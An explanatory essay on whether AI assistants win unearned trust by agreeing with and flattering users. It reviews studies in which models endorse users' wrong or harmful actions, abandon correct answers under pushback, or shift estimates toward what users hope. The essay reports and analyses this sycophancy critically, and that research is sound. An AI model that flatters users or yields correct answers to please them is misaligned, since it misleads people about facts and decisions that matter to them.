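# Does agreeing with users earn an AI system trust it has not deserved?

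## What it means for trust to be earned

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude tend to agree with their users and to praise them too much, which researchers call sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* Almost nine in ten attributed sycophancy mainly to training models on people's preferences among their answers, and three quarters thought users prefer sycophantic answers. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that was "overly flattering or agreeable". People often rate an assistant as more trustworthy when it agrees with them. Whether it deserves the extra trust depends on what trust is and what could earn it.

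Suppose a tenant plans to move out on 30 June, when her lease ends. The lease renews for another twelve months unless she gives the landlord written notice at least sixty days before that date, so by 1 May. She wrongly thinks this clause applies only to tenants who leave early, and that she doesn't need to send anything. In April she asks two AI assistants whether she is right. The first tells her that she has understood the clause correctly and that few tenants read their leases so carefully. The second tells her that she has misread it and must give notice by 1 May.

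Suppose she prefers the first answer, gives it a thumbs-up, and says in a survey that she would trust the first assistant over the second. She still posts the letter in April, because a stamp costs little compared with a year's rent.

Trust is a person's belief that an adviser is competent and well-meaning enough to depend on, and researchers usually measure it with ratings. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, such as following it, coming back for more or no longer checking it. The tenant trusts the first assistant more but relies on the second. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with systems such as autopilots and factory controls, also treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and holds that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. For example, an operator may trust a machine but leave it off because switching it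 on takes more effort than it saves.

The thumbs-up is a form of approval, an immediate favourable reaction, as a high rating or a wish to use the assistant again would be. The outcome is how her situation turns out, judged by something other than that reaction. Here it is whether she owes rent in July. Approval can be higher when quality is lower. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the name "accuracy-approval gap" to the case where the assistant that best holds to correct answers under pressure is not the one users rate most highly.

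Outcome feedback is information the user gets about whether the advice was right. If the tenant had sent nothing, she would have received it when the landlord demanded July's rent. Instead, she moves out on time, no demand arrives, and she may go on thinking the first assistant read the clause correctly.

### When trust is warranted

One way to judge a person's trust in a system is by how well it matches what the system can actually do, which Lee and See call calibration. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities is overtrust, and it leads people to use the system where they should not. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. Too little trust leads people to reject a system that would have helped them.

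Calibration concerns the level of trust. Lee and See add resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. A user who rates their trust at six out of seven both for an assistant that is right 60% of the time and for one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution, regardless of their average rating. Lee and See also add specificity, which is how well trust distinguishes between tasks, since a system can be good at one and bad at another. The tenant might have good reason to trust the first assistant with her spelling.

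None of this explains why the person trusts the system, and their trust could match its trustworthiness by luck. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) defines warranted trust by its cause. Under its definition, a person trusts a system only if they stand to lose something from a bad answer. There must also be an explicit "contract", a statement of what the person is trusting the system to do, such as read leases correctly. A system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise.

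Their example is a program with a polished interface. Well-funded teams tend to build both better interfaces and better models, so a polished interface often comes with a good model. But if a user trusts the program because of how it looks, making its predictions worse would not reduce her trust. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the predictions are excellent.

An experimenter could test this by measuring how much people trust the system, changing how well it performs, and measuring their trust again. The experimenter could handicap the system, improve it, or even replace it with an oracle that always answers correctly. For Jacovi and Miller, the size of the change in trust indicates how much of the trust was warranted, so trust can be warranted to different degrees. Warranted trust exists because the system is reliable for the task, and would fall if that reliability fell.

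In the tenant's case, the test is whether she would trust the first assistant just as much if a new version misread twice as many leases but was equally agreeable. If she would, her trust did not depend on its reliability. Unearned trust is trust that a system gains through something, such as agreement, that does not make its advice more reliable.

A good assistant can therefore attract unearned trust. If the first assistant were right about nearly every other lease, the tenant's high rating might fit its abilities well, and for most questions she would come to no harm. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) allows for this, stating that warranted trust will mostly be appropriate but appropriate trust need not be warranted. The danger comes when the assistant gets worse, or when she moves to a subject it handles badly, because the way she came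 to trust it gives her no means of noticing.

People look for more than competence in an adviser. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and so whether it is on the user's side). Agreement could plausibly increase trust on the grounds of both performance and purpose. The tenant may conclude that the first assistant knows leases and that it means well by her. Studies of sycophancy now measure these two judgments separately. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for instance, asked participants about both the model's capability and its integrity. Lee and See also report that, between people, trust based on understanding someone's motives is less fragile than trust based on their record alone. If that carries over to chatbots, an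 assistant that seems to be on the tenant's side could keep her trust through a fair number of mistakes.

### Agreement, validation, warmth and preference-matching

The first assistant told the tenant that her reading was correct and that she was a careful reader. The first statement is agreement, because it matched the verdict she already held. The second is validation, which covers praise, reassurance or endorsement of the person. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) points out that a model can do either without the other. A model that says "Yes, that's right" agrees without validating the user, while one that says "You were wise to check, but you do need to send notice" validates her but disagrees.

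Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, draw a similar line for advice on economic decisions, where there is often a figure to get right. LaMontagne, in *AI Sycophancy*, describes their terms. Numerical sycophancy is a shift in the answer itself, away from the facts and towards what the user believes. Verbal sycophancy is the flattery, reassurance and tone that make an answer feel good whether or not it is right. Suppose an assistant's own best estimate of an investment's return is 4%, the user hopes for 8%, and the assistant reports 6%. That is numerical sycophancy, however dry the wording. An enthusiastic paragraph around an honest 4% would be the verbal kind. (The pair also want to know when encouragement helps people use advice well.)

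The investment example shows that an assistant can shift its answer partway toward a user's view, which would not show up in a yes-or-no question. The assistant misled the user even though it never agreed with her 8%.

Other researchers draw much the same distinction in different terms. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, distinguish stance (what the model says) from demeanour (how it says it). *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) separates substantive sycophancy, where the model's judgment shifts with the user's, from social sycophancy, where the model flatters the user or goes along with the user's framing, though its judgment may not change.

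Warmth of tone should be treated separately from flattery, although the word "verbal" in the MIT scheme covers both. Unlike warmth, validation makes a claim about the user, which can be false, since plenty of tenants may read their leases more carefully than this one. An assistant can be warm while telling the tenant that she is about to owe a year's rent. The experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed seem to agree. On a scale from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic), they rated unwarranted praise of the user 1.74 on average, but rated subtler ways of sparing the person, through tone or softened feedback, close to neutral. In practice these properties may be harder to separate than the definitions suggest, since Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that training for warmth can introduce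 errors.

Preference-matching is wider than any of these. It means fitting answers to what a user is known or guessed to like, value or believe. Much of it is good service, such as giving vegetarian dinner ideas to a vegetarian. It becomes a problem when the answer is fitted to a user's belief about a matter of fact. The tenant is the authority on whether she wants a long or short answer and whether she would rather move or stay, but not on what her notice period is.

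Sycophancy is agreement or validation that an assistant gives because the user wants it, not because the evidence supports it. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) gives a compatible definition, which is affirmation that displaces independent judgment or a needed correction. Politeness, warmth and genuine agreement do not count as sycophancy on their own.

These distinctions can reverse a finding. Ye and colleagues compare two published tests of sycophancy. One measures whether a model gives way when a user disputes a fact, and the other measures whether it validates people and accepts their framing when they ask for personal advice. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on the first test and the least sycophantic on the second. The effect of sycophancy on trust could also reverse, depending on which behaviour the experimenter increased.

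### Being right and agreeing

Whether an assistant agrees with the user is separate from whether it is correct. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses *c* for the user's claim, *y* for the model's answer and *y*\* for the true answer. The model agrees when *y* = *c* and is correct when *y* = *y*\*. This gives four possible combinations, shown here with the lease example.

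| | The answer is correct (*y* = *y*\*) | The answer is wrong (*y* ≠ *y*\*) |
|---|---|---|
| **Agrees (*y* = *c*)** | Genuine agreement: the tenant knows she must send notice, and the assistant confirms it | Sycophantic agreement: she thinks she need not, and the assistant confirms it |
| **Disagrees (*y* ≠ *c*)** | Correct disagreement: she thinks she need not, and the assistant corrects her | Incorrect disagreement: she knows she must, and the assistant talks her out of it |

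In the researchers' example, a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5, and the model calls the user brilliant and answers 5. The answer falls in the wrong-and-agrees cell, and the compliment counts separately as sycophantic praise. Agreement and praise also seem to be separate inside the models, since the researchers could turn each up or down independently. When a question has only two possible answers, an assistant that is wrong and disagrees must be contradicting a user who was right. With more than two, both can be wrong, as when the user says 5 and the assistant says 7.

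The term "sycophantic agreement" needs care because an assistant may confirm a wrong answer out of ignorance, perhaps having misread the lease the same way the tenant did. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. If the model then agrees with a user's mistake, lack of knowledge is a poor explanation.

A good assistant agrees with users when they are right. Suppose users are right about 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions. A perfect assistant will agree with them 80% of the time. One that always agrees will be correct 80% of the time, as often as the users were without it, and one that always disagrees will be correct 20% of the time. A high rate of agreement is therefore not evidence of sycophancy unless we know how often the users were right. A sycophantic assistant agrees just as readily when they are wrong. Ye and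 colleagues accordingly scored "aligns with user beliefs when factually accurate" as a non-sycophantic behaviour in their survey, and did the same for a model that replaces a wrong answer with a right one after the user objects.

The tenant may not be able to tell from a single correct agreement whether the assistant deserves her trust. If she had read the clause correctly, the first assistant would presumably have told her so in the same words and for the same bad reason. Its answer would have been true, but her trust in it would still have been unearned. To find this out, she would have to ask again while claiming to hold the opposite view, which few people do. When no one knows the true answer, the comparison has to be subtler. Ye and colleagues describe a proposal by Atwell and colleagues that counts a model's shift towards the user as sycophantic only to the extent that it exceeds the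 shift a rational reasoner would make on the same evidence. Some shift is legitimate because a user's opinion can itself be evidence.

Experiments also need to compare an agreeable assistant with a baseline, which is a model that researchers use without instructions to be more or less agreeable. This baseline is not neutral. The one Naveed and Fain used already sided with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one set of opinion questions. A study that finds no difference between a flattering assistant and the baseline may therefore be comparing two assistants that both flatter users.

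One danger of the first assistant is that the tenant will stop looking at her lease. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself; *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes it as over-reliance on automated recommendations. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) stresses that the term applies only when the person has contrary evidence within reach, as the tenant does in her own copy of the lease. In the weak form, she never rereads it. In the strong form, she rereads it, sees the words about notice, and follows the assistant anyway. One of the two explanations Jovchevski and colleagues discuss is that people accept a machine's answer because checking takes effort, without having any special faith in the machine. Someone who has stopped checking may therefore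 rely on an assistant without trusting it very much.

There are four views of the extra trust that the first assistant won. The first is that agreement, like the polished interface, wins trust that the advice has not earned. The second is that trusting those who agree is reasonable, because a person who knows something about a subject should expect a competent adviser to agree with her more often than an incompetent one would. The third is that users discount the flattery and still gain from the information that comes with it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) supports this view. The fourth is that agreement and support are benefits in themselves, so a user who comes away encouraged has already got part of what she came for.

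## The case that agreement wins trust without better advice

The view that agreement wins unearned trust comes down to a short argument:

1. People trust an assistant more when it agrees with them.
2. The agreeing assistant is no more reliable than a less agreeable one, and may be worse.
3. The extra trust is therefore unearned.

The tenant trusts the assistant that misread her lease over the one that read it correctly, so accuracy can't be why she trusts it more.

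The argument can hold even if the agreeing assistant's advice is no worse, because people can trust even a good assistant more than it has earned. If its advice is worse, they are also drawn to the wrong adviser. Both premises must hold for the same assistants on the same kind of question. Finding that agreement won trust in chats about politics would prove little if the errors turned up in a quiz.

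### Advice about quarrels

The fullest evidence comes from Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford University, who published *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in *Science* in March 2026. They first put 11,587 queries to 11 AI models, four proprietary (from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and seven open-weight, meaning anyone can download them (from Meta, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral). Among replies that took a clear position on what the user had done or planned to do, they measured the share that endorsed it.

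On general requests for advice, human respondents endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 48 percentage points more often on average. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful, deceptive or illegal actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

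How excessive this looks depends on which people the models are compared with. Meng (2026) raised questions about the study's methods in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. In their reply, Cheng and colleagues granted that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had used strangers with no stake in the dispute, and they left open how the answers of friends or relatives would compare. Their findings about trust don't depend on this choice, because they come from experiments that compare two assistants with each other.

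These three experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four disputes from the forum. The researchers had picked disputes in which Reddit readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong but OpenAI's GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Participants didn't know the result of the vote. Each read one reply, which either endorsed the poster's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit readers. They then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute and answered questions on seven-point scales. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. In the second, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply.

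In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict they had been in and discussed it over eight turns with a live model. One version endorsed what users had done about as readily as leading commercial products do, while the other disapproved.

The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic reply or model compared with the other one, in points on the seven-point scale. "Trust in capability" and "trust in integrity" are the two halves of a standard trust questionnaire.

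| | Vignettes, varying manner (804 people) | Vignettes, varying source (801 people) | Live conversation (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
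| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People in the sycophantic condition felt 25% to 62% more in the right than those in the non-sycophantic condition, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their behaviour. In the messages they wrote, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the endorsement. The gains in trust were smaller, at roughly half a point out of seven, but they appeared in every experiment and on both halves of the questionnaire.

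In the vignettes, both premises hold for the same pair of replies. People trusted the reply that contradicted the verdict of the Reddit readers who had voted on the dispute more than the reply that matched it.

The readers' verdict serves here as the standard for who was right, and the researchers chose disputes that GPT-4o got wrong by that standard. The vignettes therefore show that people will trust a mistaken endorsement over a sound criticism. They don't show how the two assistants would compare across a mix of disputes that included many in which the user was right.

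The live conversations are more realistic but provide weaker evidence about reliability, because nobody judged who was at fault in the participants' own quarrels. Some participants were presumably in the right, and the disapproving model gave them the worse advice. The researchers had set one model to endorse and the other to disapprove, so neither verdict depended much on what had happened. That is enough for the argument, which requires only that the more trusted assistant was no more reliable. Not knowing who was at fault does weaken the claim of harm, since being less willing to apologise is a bad outcome only for someone who owes an apology.

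### Bias that people don't notice

Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Stanford (2026), the university's own report on the study, suggests that the wording helps explain this, because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. One user asked whether it had been wrong to pretend to be unemployed for two years to a girlfriend. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship. A reader could easily take that answer for a considered opinion.

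In the second vignette experiment, the sycophantic reply did more to convince participants that they were in the right when they saw its source as more objective. But how much participants said they trusted a reply was a poor guide to how much it influenced them. They rated a reply about a point higher for integrity when they thought a person had written it, but its endorsement swayed them just as much when they thought an AI had written it.

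Rathje, Ye, Globig and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar blindness in political conversations. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, participants discussed gun control with GPT-4o. One group's chatbot was told to validate their views, another's was told to question them, and a third's was given no instructions. A control group chatted about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

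Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that the validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised certainty by 4.04 points, while the disagreeable one made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. People preferred the validating chatbot and chose to talk to it. They also saw it as unbiased and the disagreeable one as highly biased.

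Political questions like these have no answer key, so one can't say which chatbot was more accurate about gun control. But participants can be wrong about whether a chatbot is biased. Both chatbots had instructions to lean, one towards the user's views and the other against them, and participants noticed only the bias against their own views. Perceived bias isn't the same as trust, but people probably wouldn't trust an adviser they thought highly biased.

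The third experiment separated validation from one-sided facts, which a sycophantic chatbot usually offers together. Some chatbots supplied facts along with their validation or disagreement, and others only validated or disagreed. The one-sided facts made attitudes more extreme. Without facts, the validating and disagreeable chatbots didn't differ in their effect on extremity. Enjoyment came from the validation, so people liked the part that told them nothing about the issue, which fits the argument. However, this finding is about enjoyment, and trust might behave differently.

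These chatbots were also more one-sided than an ordinary assistant might be. The uninstructed model didn't significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would.

### One model with four sets of instructions

Naveed and Fain tried to measure reliability and trust for the same assistants. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. They told the "objective" version to stay respectful but put accuracy first, point out problems in the user's reasoning, and hold its position unless the user offered new evidence. They told the "soft-sycophantic" version to look for reasons the user might be right and to disagree only very gently. They told the "hard-sycophantic" version to agree with and validate the user even if that made its answers less accurate. The baseline had no such instructions.

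They tested the four versions on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, while a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answer and argued for a wrong or alternative one. They also tested them on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, without user pressure. In a separate study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about receiving the wrong headphones and the other about a noisy neighbour, and revised them after feedback from one of the versions. Another AI model graded the emails from 0 to 5.

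| Version | General knowledge, no pressure | TruthfulQA, after pressure | Average improvement in emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 0.24 |

The instructions left the model's general knowledge almost unchanged but affected how readily it gave up a correct answer. Users might see little difference between the versions unless they argued back. If a user pressed a mistaken view, the hard-sycophantic version would usually accept it.

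To measure trust, Naveed and Fain had 200 other people talk to one of the versions about three policies: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, participants trusted the objective version 0.52 points less than the baseline (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others. Participants came away less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% with the baseline.

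The version that best kept to correct answers won less trust than one that often abandoned them, which appears to support the argument, but the accuracy figures and the trust ratings come from different tasks. Participants discussed policies on which reasonable people differ, so they never saw the baseline abandon a correct answer, and its failures on TruthfulQA could not have affected their ratings. Naveed and Fain caution that nobody in the study knowingly preferred a wrong answer. Participants might have trusted the assistant less if they had seen it reverse itself on a matter of fact.

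The email task, whose results can be graded, doesn't show that agreeable advice is worse. People who used the objective version lengthened their drafts by about 15 words, compared with 7 for the soft-sycophantic version, but final quality didn't differ detectably between any of the four versions. This fits the second premise, which requires only that the agreeable assistant be no better, but the support is weak because the emails may have been too easy for the quality of the feedback to matter much.

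The ratings also cast doubt on the first premise. If agreement wins trust, the hard-sycophantic version should have won the most, but it did no better than the baseline. One explanation is that the baseline was already agreeable enough. On a test of social sycophancy, it validated users in 78% of its replies, compared with 50% for the objective version and 94% for both sycophantic ones. Another explanation is that the study, with about 50 people per version, could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point.

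### Disagreement or the way it sounds

The objective version may have lost trust because of its manner. Its instructions changed both what it said and how it said it, and Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. The ratings give some reason to suspect manner, since the objective version fell further behind the baseline on respect (0.78 points) than on trust. A participant who felt slighted might have rated the assistant lower on everything.

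Cheng and colleagues' first vignette experiment varied the AI's verdict and its style independently. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect of its own on trust, while endorsing the user did. That counts against the idea that a pleasant tone alone explains the trust. It doesn't settle the matter for Naveed and Fain, because a reply's warmth doesn't determine how tactfully it delivers criticism.

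The same experiment also suggests that endorsement raises trust in the model's integrity less when the reply is warm. The reduction was 0.57 points, nearly as large as the 0.61-point gain the researchers report for endorsement, although the estimate is imprecise and barely statistically significant. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) cites other experiments in which sycophancy lowered trust when the assistant was also very friendly, because people found so much agreement inauthentic or manipulative. The first premise, that agreement wins trust, therefore holds only if the agreement doesn't look like an attempt to win trust.

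### Trust gained or trust lost

A harder problem affects almost all of this evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an assistant more when it took the user's side than when it took the other side. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the comparison model in the vignettes was instructed to be critical of the user but polite. Endorsement might have raised people's trust, or criticism might have lowered it.

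Let *A* be the trust people place in an assistant that agrees with them, *D* their trust in one that disagrees, and *N* their trust in one that takes no side. Then

*A* − *D* = (*A* − *N*) + (*N* − *D*).

The first term on the right is trust gained by agreeing, and the second is trust lost by disagreeing. In the live conversations, *A* − *D* was 0.43 points for trust in capability. That difference is entirely a gain from agreement if *N* equals *D*, and entirely a loss from disagreement if *N* equals *A*. People might even trust a noncommittal assistant less than either of the others, because it seems evasive. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities because it had no neutral condition, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge.

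Naveed and Fain's study offers a partial substitute. On one set of questions with two possible answers, where a neutral assistant would match the user's view half the time, the objective version matched it 54.8% of the time. It was therefore close to even-handed on those questions, and the baseline's lead over it could be a gain from agreement. But moving from the baseline to the hard-sycophantic version raised agreement from 71.7% to 89.5% with no detectable increase in trust. The benefit of agreement may level off early, or people may react badly to being contradicted and otherwise hardly notice how much an assistant agrees.

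In Rathje and colleagues' first experiment, comparison with the control group shows that validation made attitudes more extreme by about as much as disagreement made them less extreme. The ratings of bias look more one-sided. If people see the agreeing chatbot as unbiased and the disagreeing one as highly biased, they more likely penalised disagreement than rewarded agreement, since they would expect an ordinary assistant to be roughly unbiased.

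A neutral condition could help, but it is hard to build because people often read "neutral" replies as quiet agreement, as Cheng and colleagues found. Suppose the tenant writes that she doesn't need to send her landlord anything, and asks how to plan the move. An assistant that replies with a packing list has taken no position on the lease, but she would reasonably conclude that it saw nothing wrong with her reading. If an experimenter used that reply as the neutral one, *N* would be close to *A*, and the whole gap would look like a penalty for disagreeing. Conlon and Schwardmann avoided this problem in their study of decisions by comparing each assistant with no conversation at all, but that leaves the control group with no assistant to rate. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included both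 a neutral and a challenging assistant and held tone constant.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether one assistant gained trust by agreeing or the other lost trust by correcting the user. If the tenant is choosing between her two assistants, she will pick the one that misread her lease either way. A developer who trains a model on which of two answers users prefer likewise can't tell the two causes apart.

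The distinction affects how much she should trust the assistant she has. If agreement raised her trust, she trusts the first assistant too much and ought to discount its compliments. If disagreement lowered it, she may trust the first assistant no more than she would any chatbot, and her mistake is to trust the second too little. Warning her about flattery would then not raise her trust in the second assistant, which told her to post the letter.

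## The case that it is reasonable to trust those who agree with you

A person who speaks a little French can test a translator on sentences she already understands. If he gets those right, she has some reason to trust him with the rest. She trusts him because he agrees with her, but she isn't being vain. Her trust meets Jacovi and Miller's definition of warranted trust, because a worse translator would agree with her less often and she would trust him less.

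The same reasoning could justify some of the trust that people give to agreeable AI assistants. It needs two premises:

1. The user is right more often than chance on questions of this kind.
2. The adviser judges independently, so that it is no more likely to make a mistake because the user has made it.

If both hold, an adviser who agrees with her more often is probably more accurate. (Agreement can also suggest that an adviser shares her values, which is a separate reason for trust.)

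### How often an honest adviser agrees

Psychologists study this with an experiment called the judge-advisor system. A participant, the judge, answers a question and says how confident she is. She then hears an adviser's answer and gives a final answer. How much she changes her answer measures the adviser's influence, a form of reliance, and the experimenter can also ask her to rate the adviser. The experimenter usually writes the advice and so knows exactly how accurate it is.

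Suppose each question has two possible answers. Let *a* be the probability that the judge's first answer is right and *b* the probability that the adviser's is. If they judge independently, both are right with probability *ab*. Both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), and then they also agree, since there is only one wrong answer to give. So

P(agree) = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*b*.

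The last expression shows why the first premise matters. If *a* is above one half, 2*a* − 1 is positive, and better advisers agree more. If the judge is only guessing, every adviser agrees with her half the time, however good it is. A judge who is right only 40% of the time should prefer advisers who contradict her, because an adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with her 44% of the time, while one who is right 60% of the time will agree 48% of the time.

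Now suppose a judge who is right 70% of the time has an adviser who flatters her. On half the questions the adviser repeats her answer, so it always agrees with her and is also right 70% of the time. On the other half it answers on its own, agreeing with her 54% of the time and being right 60% of the time. Averaging the two halves gives the last row of the table.

| Adviser | Agrees with the judge | Is right |
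|---|---|---|
| Honest, moderately accurate | 54% | 60% |
| Honest, accurate | 62% | 80% |
| Honest, perfect | 70% | 100% |
| Echoes her half the time | 77% | 65% |

Ranking the three honest advisers by how often they agree with the judge puts them in the correct order, but agreement is a weak signal. If the judge puts 100 questions to each of the first two, there is about a one in seven chance that the worse one will agree at least as often as the better one. But a judge who ranks by agreement will also put the echo above everyone, including the adviser who is never wrong.

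A judge who is right 70% of the time could detect an adviser that echoes her if she knew her own accuracy. Even a perfect adviser would agree with her only 70% of the time, because it would contradict all her mistakes, so 77% agreement is too high for any honest adviser. But if she believes she is right 95% of the time, 77% will seem normal, because an honest adviser who is right 80% of the time would agree with such a person that often. Flattery could also become harder to detect by increasing her overconfidence, since Rathje and colleagues found that a validating chatbot made people more certain of their views.

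Agreement is more informative when a question has many possible answers, because two people who err independently will rarely make the same error. With five options and errors spread evenly over the four wrong ones, the accurate adviser agrees with this judge 57.5% of the time and the moderately accurate one 45%, a gap of 12.5 points instead of 8. But in practice errors tend to cluster. For example, many tenants probably misread a renewal clause in the same way.

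A user can sometimes get an independent answer by not telling the assistant her opinion. If the tenant had asked what notice her lease required without giving her own reading, the assistant would have had no view to echo. If it had then said she didn't need to send any, its agreement would have been some evidence that she was right. It might still have picked up a common misreading from its training text, in which case its error and hers would have the same source.

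### Learning whom to trust without being told who was right

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people learn about advisers in this way. They proposed that people give more weight to agreement on answers they are confident about, rather than simply counting agreements, which the researchers call the agreement-in-confidence heuristic. A judge should do this because an adviser who contradicts her is probably wrong when she is sure of her answer, but she learns little from a contradiction when she is guessing.

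By the formula, when a judge is 90% likely to be right, an adviser who is right 80% of the time will agree with her 74% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time will agree 58% of the time. When she is 55% likely to be right, those rates fall to 53% and 51%, and she will hardly be able to tell the advisers apart. The heuristic works only if her confidence is a fair guide to her accuracy.

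In the experiments, two boxes of dots flashed for 160 milliseconds and participants judged which held more. A program adjusted the difficulty so that each person's first answer was right about 70% of the time. Participants then saw a photograph of one of several virtual advisers, learned its opinion, and answered again. Half of them heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. The others did not learn whether any particular answer was right.

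The first experiment had 46 participants and four advisers, each of whom appeared 100 times. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Within each pair, one was always right when it said it was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy. The advisers' errors were independent of the participants', so both premises held.

Across all participants, people rated the accurate advisers as more competent and moved further towards their answers, and feedback made no detectable difference to either result. This is the main evidence that people can learn whom to trust without being told who was right. The evidence is weaker among the 23 people who had no feedback. They rated the accurate advisers higher, but not significantly so (*p* = 0.07), although those advisers did influence their answers significantly more. With groups this small, the study could also have missed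 a real benefit from feedback.

### Advisers who share the judge's mistakes

The second premise did not hold in the second experiment, which had another 46 participants. Pescetelli and Yeung varied the advisers' accuracy and agreement separately by controlling how often each adviser agreed with participants when they were right and when they were wrong.

| Adviser | Agrees when the judge is right | Agrees when the judge is wrong | Overall agreement | Accuracy |
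|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agrees often | 93% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 79% | 17% | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agrees often | 79% | 83% | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 64% | 50% | 60% | 60% |

Of the four advisers, the inaccurate one who agrees often is most like a sycophant, because it went along with participants' mistakes at least as readily as with their correct answers.

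Without feedback, people rated advisers who often agreed with them as more competent, and the advisers' accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings. Accuracy had some effect on how far people followed the advice, but agreement had a larger effect. The participants were right about 70% of the time, so even a perfect independent adviser would have agreed with them only about 70% of the time. They should therefore have been suspicious of advisers who agreed with them 80% of the time, but they trusted those advisers more.

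The participants with feedback did better. Accuracy affected their ratings much more than agreement did, but agreement still raised them. The argument from accuracy can't easily justify the effect of agreement here, because someone who can see how often each adviser is right has little need to infer it from agreement. Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Psychology of advisor choice*, which builds on these experiments, raises the possibility that people simply prefer agreement when it doesn't make them less accurate. If so, a liking for agreement may also explain some of the trust that looks like sensible inference in the group without feedback.

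The third experiment tested the role of confidence more directly. All three advisers were right 70% of the time, agreed with participants 58% of the time, and agreed with 30% of participants' wrong answers. They differed only in how their agreement with right answers depended on the participant's confidence. A "bias-sharing" adviser agreed with 80% of right answers when the participant was confident and 60% when she was unsure. An "anti-bias" adviser did the reverse, and an unbiased one agreed with 70% in both cases.

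If people counted agreements equally, they would have trusted all three advisers equally. Without feedback, they rated the bias-sharing adviser highest, as the heuristic predicts, but its lead was statistically reliable only over the unbiased adviser. The heuristic also predicts that the anti-bias adviser would come last, which it didn't. With feedback, people rated the anti-bias adviser above the bias-sharing one. This makes sense, because an adviser is more useful when people are unsure than when it confirms what they are already sure of.

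These advisers gave one-line opinions about dots, without praise or reasons, and participants had nothing personal at stake. Still, the experiments offer a plausible explanation for why agreement wins trust, which is that people keep using a rule that works well with independent advisers even when the adviser isn't independent. Lu and Yin have run related tests with advice from a machine.

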